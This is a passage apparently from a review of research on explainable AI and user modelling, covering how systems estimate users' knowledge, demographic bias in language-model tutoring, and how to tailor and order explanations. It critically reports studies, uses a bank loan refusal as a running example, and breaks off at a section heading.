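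Access to evidence may help in a similar way. In a fact-checking study reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, explanations didn't increase over-reliance compared with no explanation. Participants' comments suggest that they often used the underlying evidence to spot persuasive but misleading explanations.

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, have tried to measure how verifiable a model's explanations are. Raters first judge whether an answer is correct without seeing the model's justification. The researchers then sort the answers into four groups, according to whether each answer was right and whether the rater judged it correctly. Finally, they calculate how often raters who see the justification judge correctly in each group, and average the four results:

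$$v=\tfrac{1}{4}\left(v_{\text{right, judged well}}+v_{\text{right, misjudged}}+v_{\text{wrong, judged well}}+v_{\text{wrong, misjudged}}\right)$$

A rater who accepts everything scores 1 on both groups of right answers and 0 on both groups of wrong ones, for an average of 0.5, the same as guessing. An explanation that only makes people more likely to accept answers can't raise the score above that.

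Zhu and colleagues found that more accurate models tended to score lower, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to spot. They also examined the effect of training a model on which answers people prefer. Raters who had accepted one model's wrong answers to school arithmetic problems caught 71.7% of the errors once they read the justifications before this training, and 60.2% after it. Such training may make a model's mistakes sound better, along with the rest of its output.

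The raters in these comparisons were language models, whose judgements agreed only moderately with those of 19 students in a smaller test. The students judged 83.6% of mathematical answers correctly without justifications and 80.9% with them. They may have been good enough at checking the answers to need little help, like the people in Palod and colleagues' study who already knew the solution.

There is reasonable evidence that explanations help more when they are easy to check, but much less evidence that users who are better at checking them benefit more. Palod and colleagues relied on participants' self-reports, and Nicolson and colleagues didn't measure whether each clinician could verify the comparisons. A direct test would give everyone the same advice and explanations, teach a random half how to check the explanations, and count how often each half accepted right and wrong advice.

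Such a test would also need to separate the facts in an explanation from its conclusion. The refused loan applicant and the loan officer can both check her score and her number of accounts, but neither can confirm that these facts make her likely to default. Finding the figures correct might even make them more confident in a bad rule.

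## How a system estimates what a user knows

Whether users can follow or check an explanation depends on what they already know, so a system that tailors its explanations needs to estimate what they know. A *user model* is the system's stored estimate of what someone knows, believes or wants. A system can build one by asking users about themselves, assigning them to a category, drawing inferences from what they say, or testing them.

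A system that does none of this still relies on assumptions about its users, because, as Kass and Finin point out, designers build their own ideas about the user into any program. A letter that reads "ExternalRiskEstimate −0.5" makes sense only to a reader who knows the bank's variable names. One fixed set of assumptions can work well when all the users have similar knowledge and goals, but a bank's customers differ in both.

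### Asking users to rate themselves

The simplest method is to ask users how well they know a subject and store the answers. Kass and Finin objected that this takes a lot of the user's time and that people are often wrong about what they know.

Some evidence supports the second objection. In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) tested 149 people on how well they understood an AI tool that explained its decisions. How well people said they understood the tool had almost no correlation with their test scores (0.014). Their ratings of their own experience with AI had almost none either (0.006), but nearly everyone reported little experience, so a correlation would have been hard to detect.

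Asking users narrower questions may work better. In Palod and colleagues' study of exam problems, people who said they knew the solution were much better at judging the AI's unexplained answers than people who said they couldn't solve the problem. A bank would therefore probably learn more from "Do you know what this risk score measures?" than from "How much do you know about credit?" But a customer who wrongly thinks the score measures her income will still answer yes.

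### Assigning users to a class

GUIDON, a program that taught medical diagnosis using MYCIN's rules, assigned each student to one of four levels. Grouping users this way lets a system guess hundreds of things about a person from a single fact, which is useful when the person is new to the system.

The drawback of grouping users by level is that people at the same level know different things. A pharmacist and a microbiologist might both count as advanced, but the pharmacist is more likely to know why a patient needs two antibiotics, and the microbiologist is more likely to know what a stain result means. A system that treats them alike will explain too much to one and too little to the other.

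Someone also has to decide in advance what the members of each class know. Kass and Finin considered this tedious and error-prone, and warned that it could take longer than building the expert system's own store of knowledge.

### Inferring beliefs from a conversation

Kass and Finin wrote a program called GUMAC (General User Model Acquisition Component) to build a system's user model by "eavesdropping" on its conversation with the user. They first studied transcripts of a 1982 Philadelphia radio show on which callers asked an expert about their money. Several of GUMAC's rules rely on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of cooperative conversation, in which people try to say what they believe, keep to the point, and give as much information as the other person needs.

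In one example, an experienced investor and a novice with the same finances each ask how to invest $10,000. The system advises both to buy shares in growing companies. GUMAC has to work out from their answers which of them is the novice.

**Direct statement.** The experienced investor mentions owning a $10,000 Treasury bill, a short-term loan to the US government, at 7½% interest. GUMAC assumes that people believe what they say, so it records that the investor knows what a Treasury bill, an interest rate and a face value are. It doesn't assume that the investor knows everything about them, but it may still overestimate the knowledge of someone who is reading the words off a bank statement.

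**Relevancy.** An investor answers the system's question about yearly income by listing a salary of $35,000, a wife's salary of $15,000 and $5,000 from investments. GUMAC is built on the assumption that people give relevant answers, so it records that the investor believes all three are part of yearly income. The same rule can record mistaken beliefs. If someone answered with their property tax, GUMAC would record that they think property tax is needed to work out income, which contradicts the system's own knowledge. Many user models can't record such mistakes because they only mark which parts of the system's knowledge the user shares.

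**Sufficiency.** The novice answers the same question with "I earn $35,000". The system then has to ask whether the novice is married, whether the spouse works and how much she earns. Kass and Finin give four reasons why a user might leave out something the system needs: the user doesn't know what the system is trying to find out, doesn't think the information is relevant, thinks the system can manage without it, or can't supply it. In the example, GUMAC marks parts of the system's reasoning as unknown to the novice. But the novice may have taken "your yearly income" to mean one person's income, which is a natural reading, and in that case GUMAC would be inferring ignorance from an answer to an ambiguous question.

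**Generalisation.** The experienced investor has mentioned a savings account, a checking account and a certificate of deposit. The system classes all three as "bank securities", so GUMAC records that the investor knows this category too. This is the riskiest of the four inferences, because plenty of people have all three without having heard the term. The mistake could end up in the explanation. In Kass and Finin's sample, the system introduces the unfamiliar term "debt securities" by giving "bank securities", a phrase the investor never used, as an example.

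GUMAC keeps each of these conclusions unless evidence contradicts it. By the end of the conversation, its two models differ enough for the system to skip steps for the investor that it would spell out for the novice.

The example shows how the rules work, but Kass and Finin didn't test how often the rules are right. They translated the users' sentences into a formal language by hand, and wrote the sample explanations themselves because GUMAC couldn't generate any. GUMAC also had no information about a new user at the start of a conversation. Kass and Finin recommended that a practical system begin with a general model of the average user and use the rules to refine it.

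### Inferring knowledge from chat logs

Language models can read ordinary sentences, so people no longer have to translate them by hand. Watanabe and Ishimaru (2026), in *Can AI Guess What You Know?*, gave seven models the messages that 43 people had posted on Slack, a workplace chat service, over more than seven years. The models listed the technical terms in the messages and classified each as known, possibly known or unknown to a given person. Then 27 of the people rated their own knowledge of the terms from 0 to 100, without seeing the models' estimates.

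The most accurate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was wrong by 21 points on average, while the three GPT models were wrong by about 33. Watanabe and Ishimaru conclude that the models can approximate what people know but are unreliable for detailed profiles.

Even that may be generous. If people's ratings were spread evenly from 0 to 100, always guessing 50 would be off by about 26 points, less than the GPT models' error. The real ratings may have been less evenly spread, but the study doesn't include a simple comparison like this. It also treats self-ratings as the truth, so a model that correctly spotted someone's overconfidence would score worse. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

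Accuracy did not steadily improve with more messages, though estimates tended to be poor for people with very few. The number of messages per person ranged from 3 to 10,819. Watanabe and Ishimaru suggest that many messages were greetings or arrangements that revealed nothing about expertise, and that people know things they never mention at work. A bank that judged a customer's knowledge from the emails they had sent it would probably have the same problem.

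### Updating the estimate after each answer

A system can avoid some of this guesswork by asking questions with right and wrong answers. A single answer is still weak evidence, because people sometimes guess correctly or make careless mistakes. *Bayesian knowledge tracing*, a method that Albert Corbett and John Anderson developed for tutoring software in the 1990s, accounts for both.

The system starts with a probability $P(L)$ that the user knows a particular thing. It also needs the probability $s$ that someone who knows it will slip and answer wrongly, and the probability $g$ that someone who doesn't will guess correctly. After a right answer, the new probability is

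$$P(L\mid\text{right})=\frac{P(L)(1-s)}{P(L)(1-s)+(1-P(L))\,g}$$

and after a wrong answer it is

$$P(L\mid\text{wrong})=\frac{P(L)\,s}{P(L)\,s+(1-P(L))(1-g)}$$

Suppose a bank asks customers what its risk score measures and offers five possible answers. It believes that 40% of customers know, that 10% of those who know will answer wrongly by mistake, and that 20% of those who don't know will guess correctly. Out of 100 customers, 40 know, and 36 of them answer correctly. Of the 60 who don't know, 12 guess correctly. So 48 customers answer correctly, and the probability that a customer who answers correctly knows what the score measures is 36/48, or 0.75. The other 52 answer wrongly, and only 4 of them know, so the probability that a customer who answers wrongly knows is 4/52, or about 0.08.

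In a tutoring program, the user may also learn something from each question. If $t$ is the chance of learning it at that step, the system adds a final adjustment:

$$P(L_{\text{next}})=P(L\mid\text{answer})+\bigl(1-P(L\mid\text{answer})\bigr)\,t$$

With $t$ at 0.1, the 0.75 would rise to 0.775 and the 0.08 to about 0.17.

The result depends heavily on the guessing rate. If the bank instead asked a yes-or-no question, such as whether its rule would approve a certain applicant, half the customers who didn't know would guess correctly. A right answer would then raise the probability from 0.40 to only 0.55. Two right answers to five-option questions about the same thing would raise it to 0.93, if the customer learned nothing between them.

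Knowledge tracing suits tutoring because students expect to answer many questions. A bank could ask a customer one or two at most, because someone who has just been refused a loan won't want to sit a test. The method also treats a user as either knowing something or not, so it doesn't distinguish a customer who thinks the score measures her income from one who has no idea what it measures, although they need different explanations.

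### Which characteristics are worth estimating

A user model can include more than what the user knows, and researchers have tried tailoring explanations to age, gender and personality. Nimmo and colleagues tested whether such characteristics are related to how people use and understand explanations.

The 149 participants spent 20 minutes checking the work of an AI that had labelled internet comments as toxic or non-toxic. LIME highlighted the ten words that contributed most to each label, and a bar chart showed each word's contribution. Participants then answered 12 questions about how the system worked, scored out of 15. They had already filled in a ten-item questionnaire on five personality traits and rated their experience with AI.

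When the researchers considered the characteristics together, only age and openness, meaning curiosity about new ideas, were related to test scores. Scores fell by about 0.055 points per year of age, or 2.2 points over 40 years, and by about half a point for each step up the seven-point openness scale. Age and the five personality traits together accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores. The characteristics predicted trust, perceived comprehension and how much people used the tool even less well.

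Nimmo and colleagues conclude that members of the public may be more alike than different, and question whether explanations are worth personalising in such fine detail. They also suspect that the openness result comes from their short questionnaire, which measures that trait less reliably than the others.

In the study, 95% of participants rated their experience with AI between 1 and 4 out of 10, so the results don't show that expertise is unimportant. Everyone also got the same kind of explanation, so even if older people do find word highlights harder to understand, a designer wouldn't know what to show them instead.

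Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024), in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, tailored explanations to particular people and found large benefits. They used a tutoring program that teaches an algorithm for solving constraint problems, in which several choices have to fit together. The program gives hints and can explain in up to six pages why it gave them.

An earlier study of the same program had found that students with a low need for cognition, meaning they were less inclined to do demanding mental work, paid less attention to these explanations. Students low in conscientiousness learned more when they had the explanations, while highly conscientious students learned less. Bahel and colleagues therefore recruited students who scored below the median on both traits. For 23 of them, the first page of the explanation opened automatically with each hint, and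 if they tried to close it within 27 seconds, a message encouraged them to keep reading. The other 16 had to click a button to see any explanation.

Three students in the first group never received a hint, which left 20 for the analysis:

| | Explanation opened automatically | Explanation opened on request |
|---|---|---|
| Students analysed | 20 | 16 |
| Went beyond the first page | 14 | 3 |
| Average time looking at explanations, per hint | 34.1 seconds | 6.6 seconds |
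| Share of possible improvement achieved between tests | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Seven of the ten students who saw the message dismissed it, and opening the page automatically seems to have mattered more. Both groups rated the explanations positively. Students who received them automatically tended to find them more distracting and confusing, but these differences were not statistically significant.

The difference in learning was almost three standard deviations, which is extraordinarily large for a change to when a window opens. The samples were small, and the last two rows leave out a few outliers and students with missing eye-tracking data. Someone should repeat the experiment before designers rely on it.

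Nimmo's and Bahel's results can both be true, because the researchers asked different questions. Nimmo and colleagues asked whether people with different traits understand the same explanation equally well. They showed everyone the highlighted words, so a reluctance to click on explanations couldn't make much difference. They also didn't measure need for cognition. Bahel and colleagues changed how they delivered explanations to people they expected to ignore them.

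Bahel's experiment also doesn't show that anyone needs to measure these traits. It included no students who scored high on them, and opening the explanation automatically might have helped those students too. The earlier study gives some reason to doubt this, but a direct test would need to try both versions on both kinds of student.

The case is stronger for estimating what people know about the task and what they need to do. Bahel and colleagues cite a study of a decision game in which explanations of an AI's suggestions helped only less skilled players. They also cite a study of a simulated system for managing a speech impairment, in which patients preferred less detail than clinicians did. The second result is about preference rather than comprehension, but a person's role is at least easy to find out. Personality questionnaires take time, and Nimmo and colleagues think that building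 a personality profile makes sense only for systems that people use repeatedly. The bank would do better to find out whether the refused applicant knows what the risk score measures, and whether she wants to reapply or challenge the decision.

### Inferring ability from demographics

The ages, addresses and incomes that a bank already has on file can be a poor guide to what its customers know. In Nimmo's results, age, gender and experience with AI together accounted for less than 6% of the variation in test scores, so a bank that simplified its letters for everyone over 60, instead of asking customers what they know, would misjudge many of them.

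Language models may guess what a user knows without anyone intending it. In *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024) told nine models that they were teaching, for example, "a low-income student", without saying anything about the student's ability. In one task, the models chose the most suitable of several explanations at different levels of difficulty. In another, they wrote an explanation, and the researchers measured its difficulty with readability formulas, which estimate a US school grade from features such as word and sentence length.

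The models treated students differently in every demographic category, most by income and disability and least by gender and race. The differences by income closely matched those between students described as beginner, average or expert. When GPT-4o explained exchange rates, it gave the low-income student an example about swapping apples for oranges but assumed the high-income student might work in international business.

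The differences did not always follow stereotypes. GPT-4o chose easier texts for female students than for male students, and harder texts for disabled students than for non-disabled students. When it wrote the explanations itself, both patterns reversed. This makes the problem difficult to correct by telling the model to aim higher for a particular group.

Weissburg and colleagues' scores also can't show how large the differences were, because they rescaled the results within each category:

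$$Z=\frac{\text{score for this group}-\text{average for the category}}{\text{standard deviation within the category}}$$

Three income groups would get the same $Z$ scores whether their texts were at grade levels 9.9, 10 and 10.1 or at levels 8, 10 and 12. Only the differences in the second case would be likely to matter to a reader.

In *Compounding Disadvantage*, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) gave four models invented profiles of Indian and American students that combined characteristics such as income, disability, location and type of college. Income affected the difficulty of explanations in every model, while caste and race mostly had no significant effect. When explaining questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, GPT-4o-mini wrote at an average grade level of 11.23 for high-income Americans and 10.62 for low-income ones. That difference is small, but differences accumulated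 across characteristics, and the gap between the most and least privileged profiles reached 2.55 grade levels.

The models did this even when a profile contained better evidence of ability. Students enter the Indian Institutes of Technology through a highly competitive exam, yet GPT-4o-mini wrote at level 10.70 for disabled students at these institutes and 11.38 for the others.

Grade levels are an imperfect measure of mathematical explanations, because a readability formula may treat a column of equations without full stops as one very long sentence. They also don't measure whether an explanation is correct. In an example from Gupta and colleagues, Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model, explained the same circuit problem at level 18.66 for a wealthy student at an elite institute and level 8.42 for a disabled, low-income student from a rural area. Both explanations found the voltage across a capacitor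 by simple subtraction, which is wrong for this kind of circuit. The easier explanation spent more space on basic definitions, which would help someone who needed them, but the model had no evidence that this student did.

Somewhat newer models still have this problem. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) repeated Weissburg's choosing task and scored models from 0 to 1, with higher scores for treating groups more alike. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 0.43, GPT-4.1 0.41, and o4-mini, a reasoning model, 0.25. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.68, and a small Llama model with three billion parameters scored highest, at 0.87. A high score doesn't necessarily mean that a model tailors well, since it could treat groups alike by ignoring the description of the student.

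*Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026) found similar problems when six models gave advice about students' education. Of 756 combinations of student group, situation and amount of information, 111 showed a statistically significant bias. For example, when the models had little information, they were less likely to favour immigrant students in decisions about who was gifted. This suggests demographics may have more influence when a model has little other information.

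Removing demographic details from the prompt would help, but Weissburg and colleagues cite evidence that models can infer them from names, school postcodes and the way people write. It is safer to also give the system direct evidence of what the user knows, although a biased starting estimate can still do damage. Suppose the bank's system starts with a 0.2 probability that a low-income customer knows what the risk score measures, instead of the 0.4 it uses for everyone else. After one right answer, knowledge tracing would raise the estimate to 0.53 for her and 0.75 for another customer. If the threshold for leaving out the explanation were 0.7, she would have to answer a second question correctly to receive the same letter as the other customer. If the bank asked only one question, she could not receive that letter.

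## Choosing and ordering what to tell a given user

Once a system has estimated what a user knows, it still needs a procedure that uses the estimate to choose facts and put them in order. Early procedures varied how much detail a user received. Later ones have varied the kind of information or changed only the order of the sentences.

### Keeping concepts within a user's range

Wallis and Shortliffe published one of the earliest procedures in 1982. It was part of the program they wrote in response to answers like MYCIN's ranking of drug pairs. The program answers questions such as "How does A cause B?" from a causal chain, a series of concepts in which each causes the next. Whoever adds a concept to the chain scores its complexity (how hard it is) and importance (how much the argument depends on it). Users rate their own expertise from 1 to 10.

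If the user's expertise is $E$, the program

1. takes the chain of concepts that leads from A to B,
2. keeps both ends, whatever their scores,
3. keeps each concept in between if its complexity is from $E$ to $E+2$,
4. keeps any other concept if its importance is at least $E+2$, and
5. drops the rest, bridging each gap with a statement that links the concepts on either side.

The lower limit on complexity removes what the user would probably find obvious, and the upper limit removes what would be too hard. A user who asks for more detail raises the upper limit by another two points.

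Wallis and Shortliffe use the example of how overactive parathyroid glands, which regulate calcium in the body, cause kidney stones. The table gives the concepts' scores and shows which ones the program keeps.

| Concept, from cause to effect | Complexity | Importance | Expertise 3 | Expertise 3, more detail | Expertise 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overactive parathyroid glands | 3 | 8 | Kept | Kept | Kept |
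| Raised cyclic AMP (a chemical messenger) | 9 | 1 | | | |
| More active osteoclasts (cells that break down bone) | 8 | 1 | | | Kept |
| Bone breakdown | 6 | 3 | | Kept | Kept |
| High blood calcium | 3 | 8 | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| High urinary calcium | 7 | 4 | | Kept | Kept |
| Calcium-based kidney stones | 2 | 3 | | | |
| Kidney stones | 1 | 6 | Kept | Kept | Kept |

At expertise 3, the range is 3 to 5, and the user learns that the glands cause high blood calcium, which causes the stones. When the user asks for more detail, the range widens to 3 to 7, which adds two steps to the explanation. The user now learns that the glands cause bone to break down, which raises calcium in the blood. This raises calcium in the urine, which causes the stones.

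The user then changes the expertise setting to 7 and asks a narrower question, how the glands cause bone to break down. The range is now 7 to 9, so the program includes the two hardest concepts. The glands raise cyclic AMP, which makes the osteoclasts more active, and they break down the bone.

For a user with expertise 6, the program would normally leave out high blood calcium as too obvious, because its complexity is only 3. But its importance is 8, exactly two points above the user's expertise, so the program keeps it. Without it, the explanation would go straight from bone to urine.

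Because of the rule for importance, the people who know least get some of the longest explanations, an odd consequence that Wallis and Shortliffe don't discuss. For a complete beginner, at expertise 1, the program keeps any concept with an importance of 3 or more. The beginner therefore sees six of the eight concepts, including urinary calcium, which has a complexity of 7, while someone at expertise 3 sees only three. A fixed threshold for importance would avoid this.

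### Difficult links and uncertain conclusions

The link between two easy concepts can be difficult to understand, so the program also scores links. If a link is too complex for the user, the program adds a short passage its designers wrote to explain the mechanism.

One of Wallis and Shortliffe's examples concerns a test on amniotic fluid, the fluid around a fetus. High levels of bilirubin compounds suggest that the fetus's red blood cells are breaking down. This reasoning goes from an effect to its likely cause, so the program first explains how the cause produces the effect. The breakdown releases the compounds into the fetus's blood, and they pass from there into the fluid. The program then adds that the test isn't conclusive, because the mother's blood could have entered the fluid through an injury or an earlier amniocentesis (a procedure that draws off some of the fluid with a needle).

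This is better than MYCIN's bare certainty figure of 0.8. A physician who knows that the patient had an amniocentesis last week now has a specific reason to doubt the conclusion.

### Why a neural network can't use the method directly

The program can skip a step in the chain because someone has written out the whole chain, named every concept in it and scored each one. A neural network contains numerical weights instead, and a feature attribution doesn't show any steps between the inputs and the output or how hard they would be to understand.

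A bank could write by hand a chain such as "missed payments lower an applicant's risk score, and a low score combined with a short record of repaid accounts makes the model predict arrears." The refused loan applicant could follow this, but the first half is general knowledge about credit, and only the second half describes the bank's model, which takes the risk score as given. A language model could draft the chain and its scores in seconds, but someone would still have to check that the draft matched what the bank's model did.

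The fixed scores are also a weakness, because the same concept may need a different score in another conversation. Wallis and Shortliffe point out that biochemical detail matters little for understanding most hormonal disorders but a lot for understanding glycogen storage diseases, in which the body can't store or use sugar properly. They hoped a later program could work out the scores itself. Other researchers have since dropped the scores and tried to calculate the smallest explanation a user needs, which requires a formal model of the user's beliefs.

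Wallis and Shortliffe report no trial with physicians or students. The two-point range is a sensible guess about how much people can take in, but they don't show that it is better than one point or four.

### Parts for experts, processes for novices

In *Tailoring Object Descriptions to a User's Level of Expertise*, Paris (1988) objected that Wallis and Shortliffe had mainly varied the amount of detail, when experts and novices might need different kinds of information. Paris compared descriptions of the same devices in adult and junior encyclopedias, school textbooks and two car manuals, one for mechanics and one for beginners.

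The books for knowledgeable readers mostly listed an object's parts and their properties. *Collier's Encyclopedia* introduced a telephone handset as a receiver and a transmitter in one housing, then described each, including a diaphragm clamped at its edges to improve the response to high frequencies. *Britannica Junior* instead explained how the telephone carries a voice. Sound waves make an aluminium disc vibrate, the disc squeezes grains of carbon together, current flows more easily through the packed grains, and the changing current makes another disc vibrate in the receiver.

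According to Paris, experts can work out how parts fit together, so describing the process would tell them what they already know. A list of parts doesn't tell novices how the thing works, because they can't work that out themselves.

Paris built this into TAILOR, a program that describes devices. Its user model lists the objects a user knows and the basic concepts, such as electricity, that the user understands. TAILOR describes an object by its parts if the user knows the object, the broader category it belongs to, or at least half of its important working parts. Otherwise, it describes the process. It makes the same choice for each part.

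Suppose TAILOR is describing a telephone to a user who knows about loudspeakers and electricity but not microphones. The telephone's two main working parts are the transmitter, a kind of microphone, and the receiver, a kind of loudspeaker. Because the user knows about one of the two, TAILOR starts by listing the parts. At the transmitter, it switches to explaining the process: sound waves from a person's voice hit a diaphragm, which vibrates and makes the current vary. It then switches back to parts and describes the receiver simply as a loudspeaker with a small aluminium diaphragm.

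This avoids much of the trouble with assigning users to classes. The program checks what each user knows about each part, so it no longer has to treat a pharmacist and a microbiologist as having the same level of expertise. TAILOR could produce eight different descriptions of one type of telephone, starting from the list of parts.

TAILOR also limits how much detail it gives about a process. If the finer steps depend on a concept the user doesn't understand, such as electricity, it leaves them out and afterwards offers to show them.

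Wallis and Shortliffe's program gives experts the finest steps of the mechanism, while TAILOR leaves the mechanism out, partly because people ask the two programs different questions. They ask TAILOR to describe objects such as a telephone, and a list of parts is enough for that. They ask Wallis and Shortliffe's program to explain causes, such as how a gland causes kidney stones, which requires the mechanism. An expert who asks for a cause wants the steps they don't already know.

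Paris's evidence is about what writers do. The encyclopedias' editors may have understood their readers well, but Paris did not test whether novices learn more from a description of a process or whether experts prefer a list of parts. Junior encyclopedias are written for children, so their style may reflect the readers' age as much as what those readers know about telephones. Paris presents the rules for switching between the two styles, such as the threshold of half the parts, as rules of thumb that psychological experiments might later replace.

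TAILOR has another weakness that matters more in a long conversation. After each description, it adds the objects it described to its model of what the user knows. If the description confused the user, the next one will rely on knowledge the user doesn't have.

Still, the distinction between parts and process helps in choosing between explanations. "Score 74, accounts 14" is a list of parts, and a loan officer who knows how lending works can learn a lot from it. More figures wouldn't explain the process to the applicant, who first needs to know where the score comes from, what the bank compares it with, and how that comparison led to a refusal.

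### Rearranging the sentences

A system that selects which facts to tell a user can leave out one the user needs. Munduku and Negre (2026), in *Learning from How Users Interpret*, tested a form of tailoring that avoids this risk. They gave everyone the same sentences and varied only the order, using a profile of what each person had emphasised in their own earlier writing.

The 122 participants first read about four things they might pay for: a phone plan, a cleaner for their home, a delivery of ingredients to cook with, and an activity outdoors. Each description had six pieces of information:

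- the price,
- how to get there or gain access,
- what the offer includes,
- what the experience is like,
- when it is available, and
- the conditions of use.

Participants then wrote freely about how they understood the situation. Nobody asked them to rank anything.

A program compared each sentence they wrote with each of the six pieces of information, and gave each pair a score for similarity of meaning. A piece of information counted as mentioned if its best score, $m_i$, reached 0.46. The program then calculated its share of the total for everything the person had mentioned:

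$$\text{emphasis}_i=\frac{m_i}{\sum_j m_j}$$

For example, suppose that someone's writing about the phone plan has a match score of 0.8 for price, 0.6 for conditions and 0.6 for availability, and below 0.46 for everything else. These three scores add up to 2.0, so price gets an emphasis of 0.4 and the other two get 0.3 each. The program put the results from the four pieces of writing on a common scale and averaged them to get a profile.

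The program orders a new explanation by how much the person has emphasised each piece of information, starting with the most emphasised. A language model has also recorded which pieces the person tended to mention in the same sentence, and the program moves the most closely linked pair together. For example, if price comes first and access comes sixth, but the person usually mentions them together, access moves up to second. This step changed only 28 of the 122 orders, so most of the tailoring came from emphasis.

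The test used four new recommendations: a film, an exhibition, a cooking workshop and a concert. Each explanation had six short sentences, one for each kind of information. Every participant saw one explanation in each of four orders:

- **Own profile:** the order built from the participant's own writing.
- **Another person's profile:** the order built in the same way from someone else's writing.
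- **Population profile:** an order built from the average of the other 121 profiles.
- **Language model:** an order chosen by Mistral-7B, a small model, which received the participant's profile, the sentences and the situation.

The explanation then disappeared, and participants reported whether they would accept the recommendation. They next answered two multiple-choice questions, one about a single fact and one that required combining at least two facts. Finally, they rated how well they had understood.

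| Order | All questions correct | Single fact | Combining facts | Agreed that they had understood | Would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own profile | 86.5% | 89.3% | 83.6% | 63.1% | 39.3% |
| Another person's profile | 66.0% | 72.1% | 59.8% | 32.8% | 41.0% |
| Population profile | 63.9% | 68.9% | 59.0% | 34.4% | 45.9% |
| Language model | 73.0% | 81.1% | 64.8% | 44.3% | 45.9% |

People understood most when the order of an explanation matched their own writing, and the differences from the other three orders were all statistically significant (p < 0.001). Explanations stayed on the screen for a median of 38 seconds with their own order and 40 to 42 seconds with the others, so longer reading doesn't explain the better understanding.

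The comparison with another person's profile is the most convincing part of the design. The study used each profile once for its owner and once for someone else, so both conditions had the same set of orders, matched to different people. An order that was easier for everybody would have helped both conditions about equally.

Users' perceived comprehension rose along with their objective comprehension, which often doesn't happen. Their acceptance of recommendations did not reliably change (p = 0.795). Someone who understands a recommendation properly may see a good reason to turn it down, but the study can't show whether that happened because it didn't establish which recommendations were right for which users.

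### How far to trust the result

A gain of 20 percentage points is very large for rearranging six sentences that took well under a minute to read, and it is hard to explain. The questions were the same for every order, and the program that set the order did not use them. Putting people's favourite topics first should help them remember those topics, but perhaps at the expense of the others. To produce this gain, the order would have to make the whole explanation easier to absorb, and Munduku and Negre acknowledge that they did not identify how.

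Participants couldn't look back at the explanation, so the questions tested memory as well as understanding. A borrower who can reread the bank's letter might benefit much less.

The advantage also didn't hold for one of the four recommendations, where people did better with the language model's order (78.3%) than with their own (73.4%). The language model could take the content of each explanation into account, while the program gave each person the same order every time. A newer model might do better than Mistral-7B, which was far behind the best models by 2026.

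The participants were unpaid volunteers from lecture halls, social media and a group of doctoral students, so they were probably better than most people at reading short texts. Each profile came from only four pieces of writing. The method for extracting the profiles comes from separate research that the paper cites anonymously, and the researchers didn't recheck its accuracy on the new data. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment.

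Munduku and Negre also didn't compare their profiles with the much simpler method of asking people what matters most to them and putting that first. In earlier work, they had ordered explanations by how important users said the content was, and found that the effects depended on how much time people had to read. If asking works just as well, a bank could replace four writing tasks with one question.

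The experiment also measured how well people understood facts about an event, such as the conditions of a booking. It didn't test whether they knew why the system had recommended the event, so someone could answer every question correctly without knowing the reason.

### Personal explanations that people like

Tailoring can also make explanations more popular without making them more useful. Tintarev and Masthoff (2012), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, ran four experiments on explanations of films and cameras. They considered an explanation effective if people's opinion of an item stayed the same once they knew it better. Participants rated an item from 1 to 7 after reading the explanation, tried it, and rated it again:

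$$\text{change}=|\text{rating before}-\text{rating after}|$$

If someone expects to give a film 6 and then gives it 4, the change is 2. A smaller change is better because it means the explanation gave a more accurate impression of the film.

Participants first stated which features mattered to them and what they liked. One group then saw explanations based on those preferences, such as a mention of a favourite actor. Another saw explanations based on features unrelated to their preferences, and a third saw only a general sign of popularity, such as whether a film was in a top 100 list. In the first three experiments, participants read Amazon reviews as a substitute for trying the item, and in the last they watched short films.

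| Experiment | Change, features not personalised | Change, personalised | Satisfaction, features not personalised | Satisfaction, personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, first version | 1.14 | 1.40 | 2.50 | 3.09 |
| Films, revised version | 0.96 | 1.33 | 2.72 | 3.31 |
| Cameras | 1.14 | 1.88 | 2.38 | 3.27 |
| Short films | 1.78 | 1.69 | 3.51 | 3.21 |

People rated their satisfaction with each explanation from 1 to 7 before they tried the item. They rated personalised explanations higher in the first three experiments, and the difference was significant in the first film experiment and the camera experiment. But the personalised explanations gave them a less accurate impression of the item.

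Tintarev and Masthoff conclude that personalisation was detrimental, a stronger claim than their results justify. The difference in accuracy between the personalised and unpersonalised features was statistically significant only for cameras. The difference slightly reversed when people watched the films, though they didn't know many of the actors, so personalised explanations were less useful. The experiments were also small, with 33 to 48 people divided among the groups.

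For cameras, the unpersonalised explanation always gave the type, brand and price, the features that a panel of 11 university staff and photography club members had rated most important overall. The personalised explanation gave the three features that the participant had chosen. In the personalised group, 1.6% of ratings were missing because people felt unable to judge the camera, compared with 16.7% in the other group. Giving people the features they had chosen made them more willing to form an opinion, but that opinion was more likely to change.

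People who know little about cameras may ask for the wrong information. Someone might ask about zoom and weight without realising that the type of camera matters more. In that case, a good general explanation would help them more than one based on their preferences.

But the missing ratings also make the comparison less reliable. The people who declined to judge a camera were probably the least certain, and leaving them out may have made the unpersonalised explanations look better than they were. The measure is also biased towards explanations that leave people neutral, because a first rating of 4 can change by at most three points, while a first rating of 7 can change by six. When people watched the short films, the general indication of popularity did best on this measure, with an average change of 1.09, even though after reading it people couldn't rate the film in 29% of cases.

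Personalised arguments may also persuade users. Tintarev and Masthoff cite research on house-hunting in which arguments tailored to what buyers cared about made them more likely to choose a particular house. It was much harder to find out whether they would have enjoyed living there. A company could easily take a higher acceptance rate as evidence that its tailored explanations work.

Little other research exists to settle the matter. Wardatzky, Inel and colleagues (2024) surveyed 124 papers that tested explanations of recommendations on users, and they note that researchers rarely examine how users' characteristics affect their view of an explanation.

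The two sets of experiments are compatible. Munduku and Negre kept all the information and tested whether people took it in, while Tintarev and Masthoff changed the information and tested whether it gave people an accurate impression. That difference would matter in the bank's letter if the refused applicant said she cared most about her risk score. A letter that selected facts by her preferences might include only the score, and she would never learn that four more accounts paid on time would also have brought approval. A letter that only changed the order would start with the score and still include the accounts.

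## Calculating an explanation from a model of the user's beliefs

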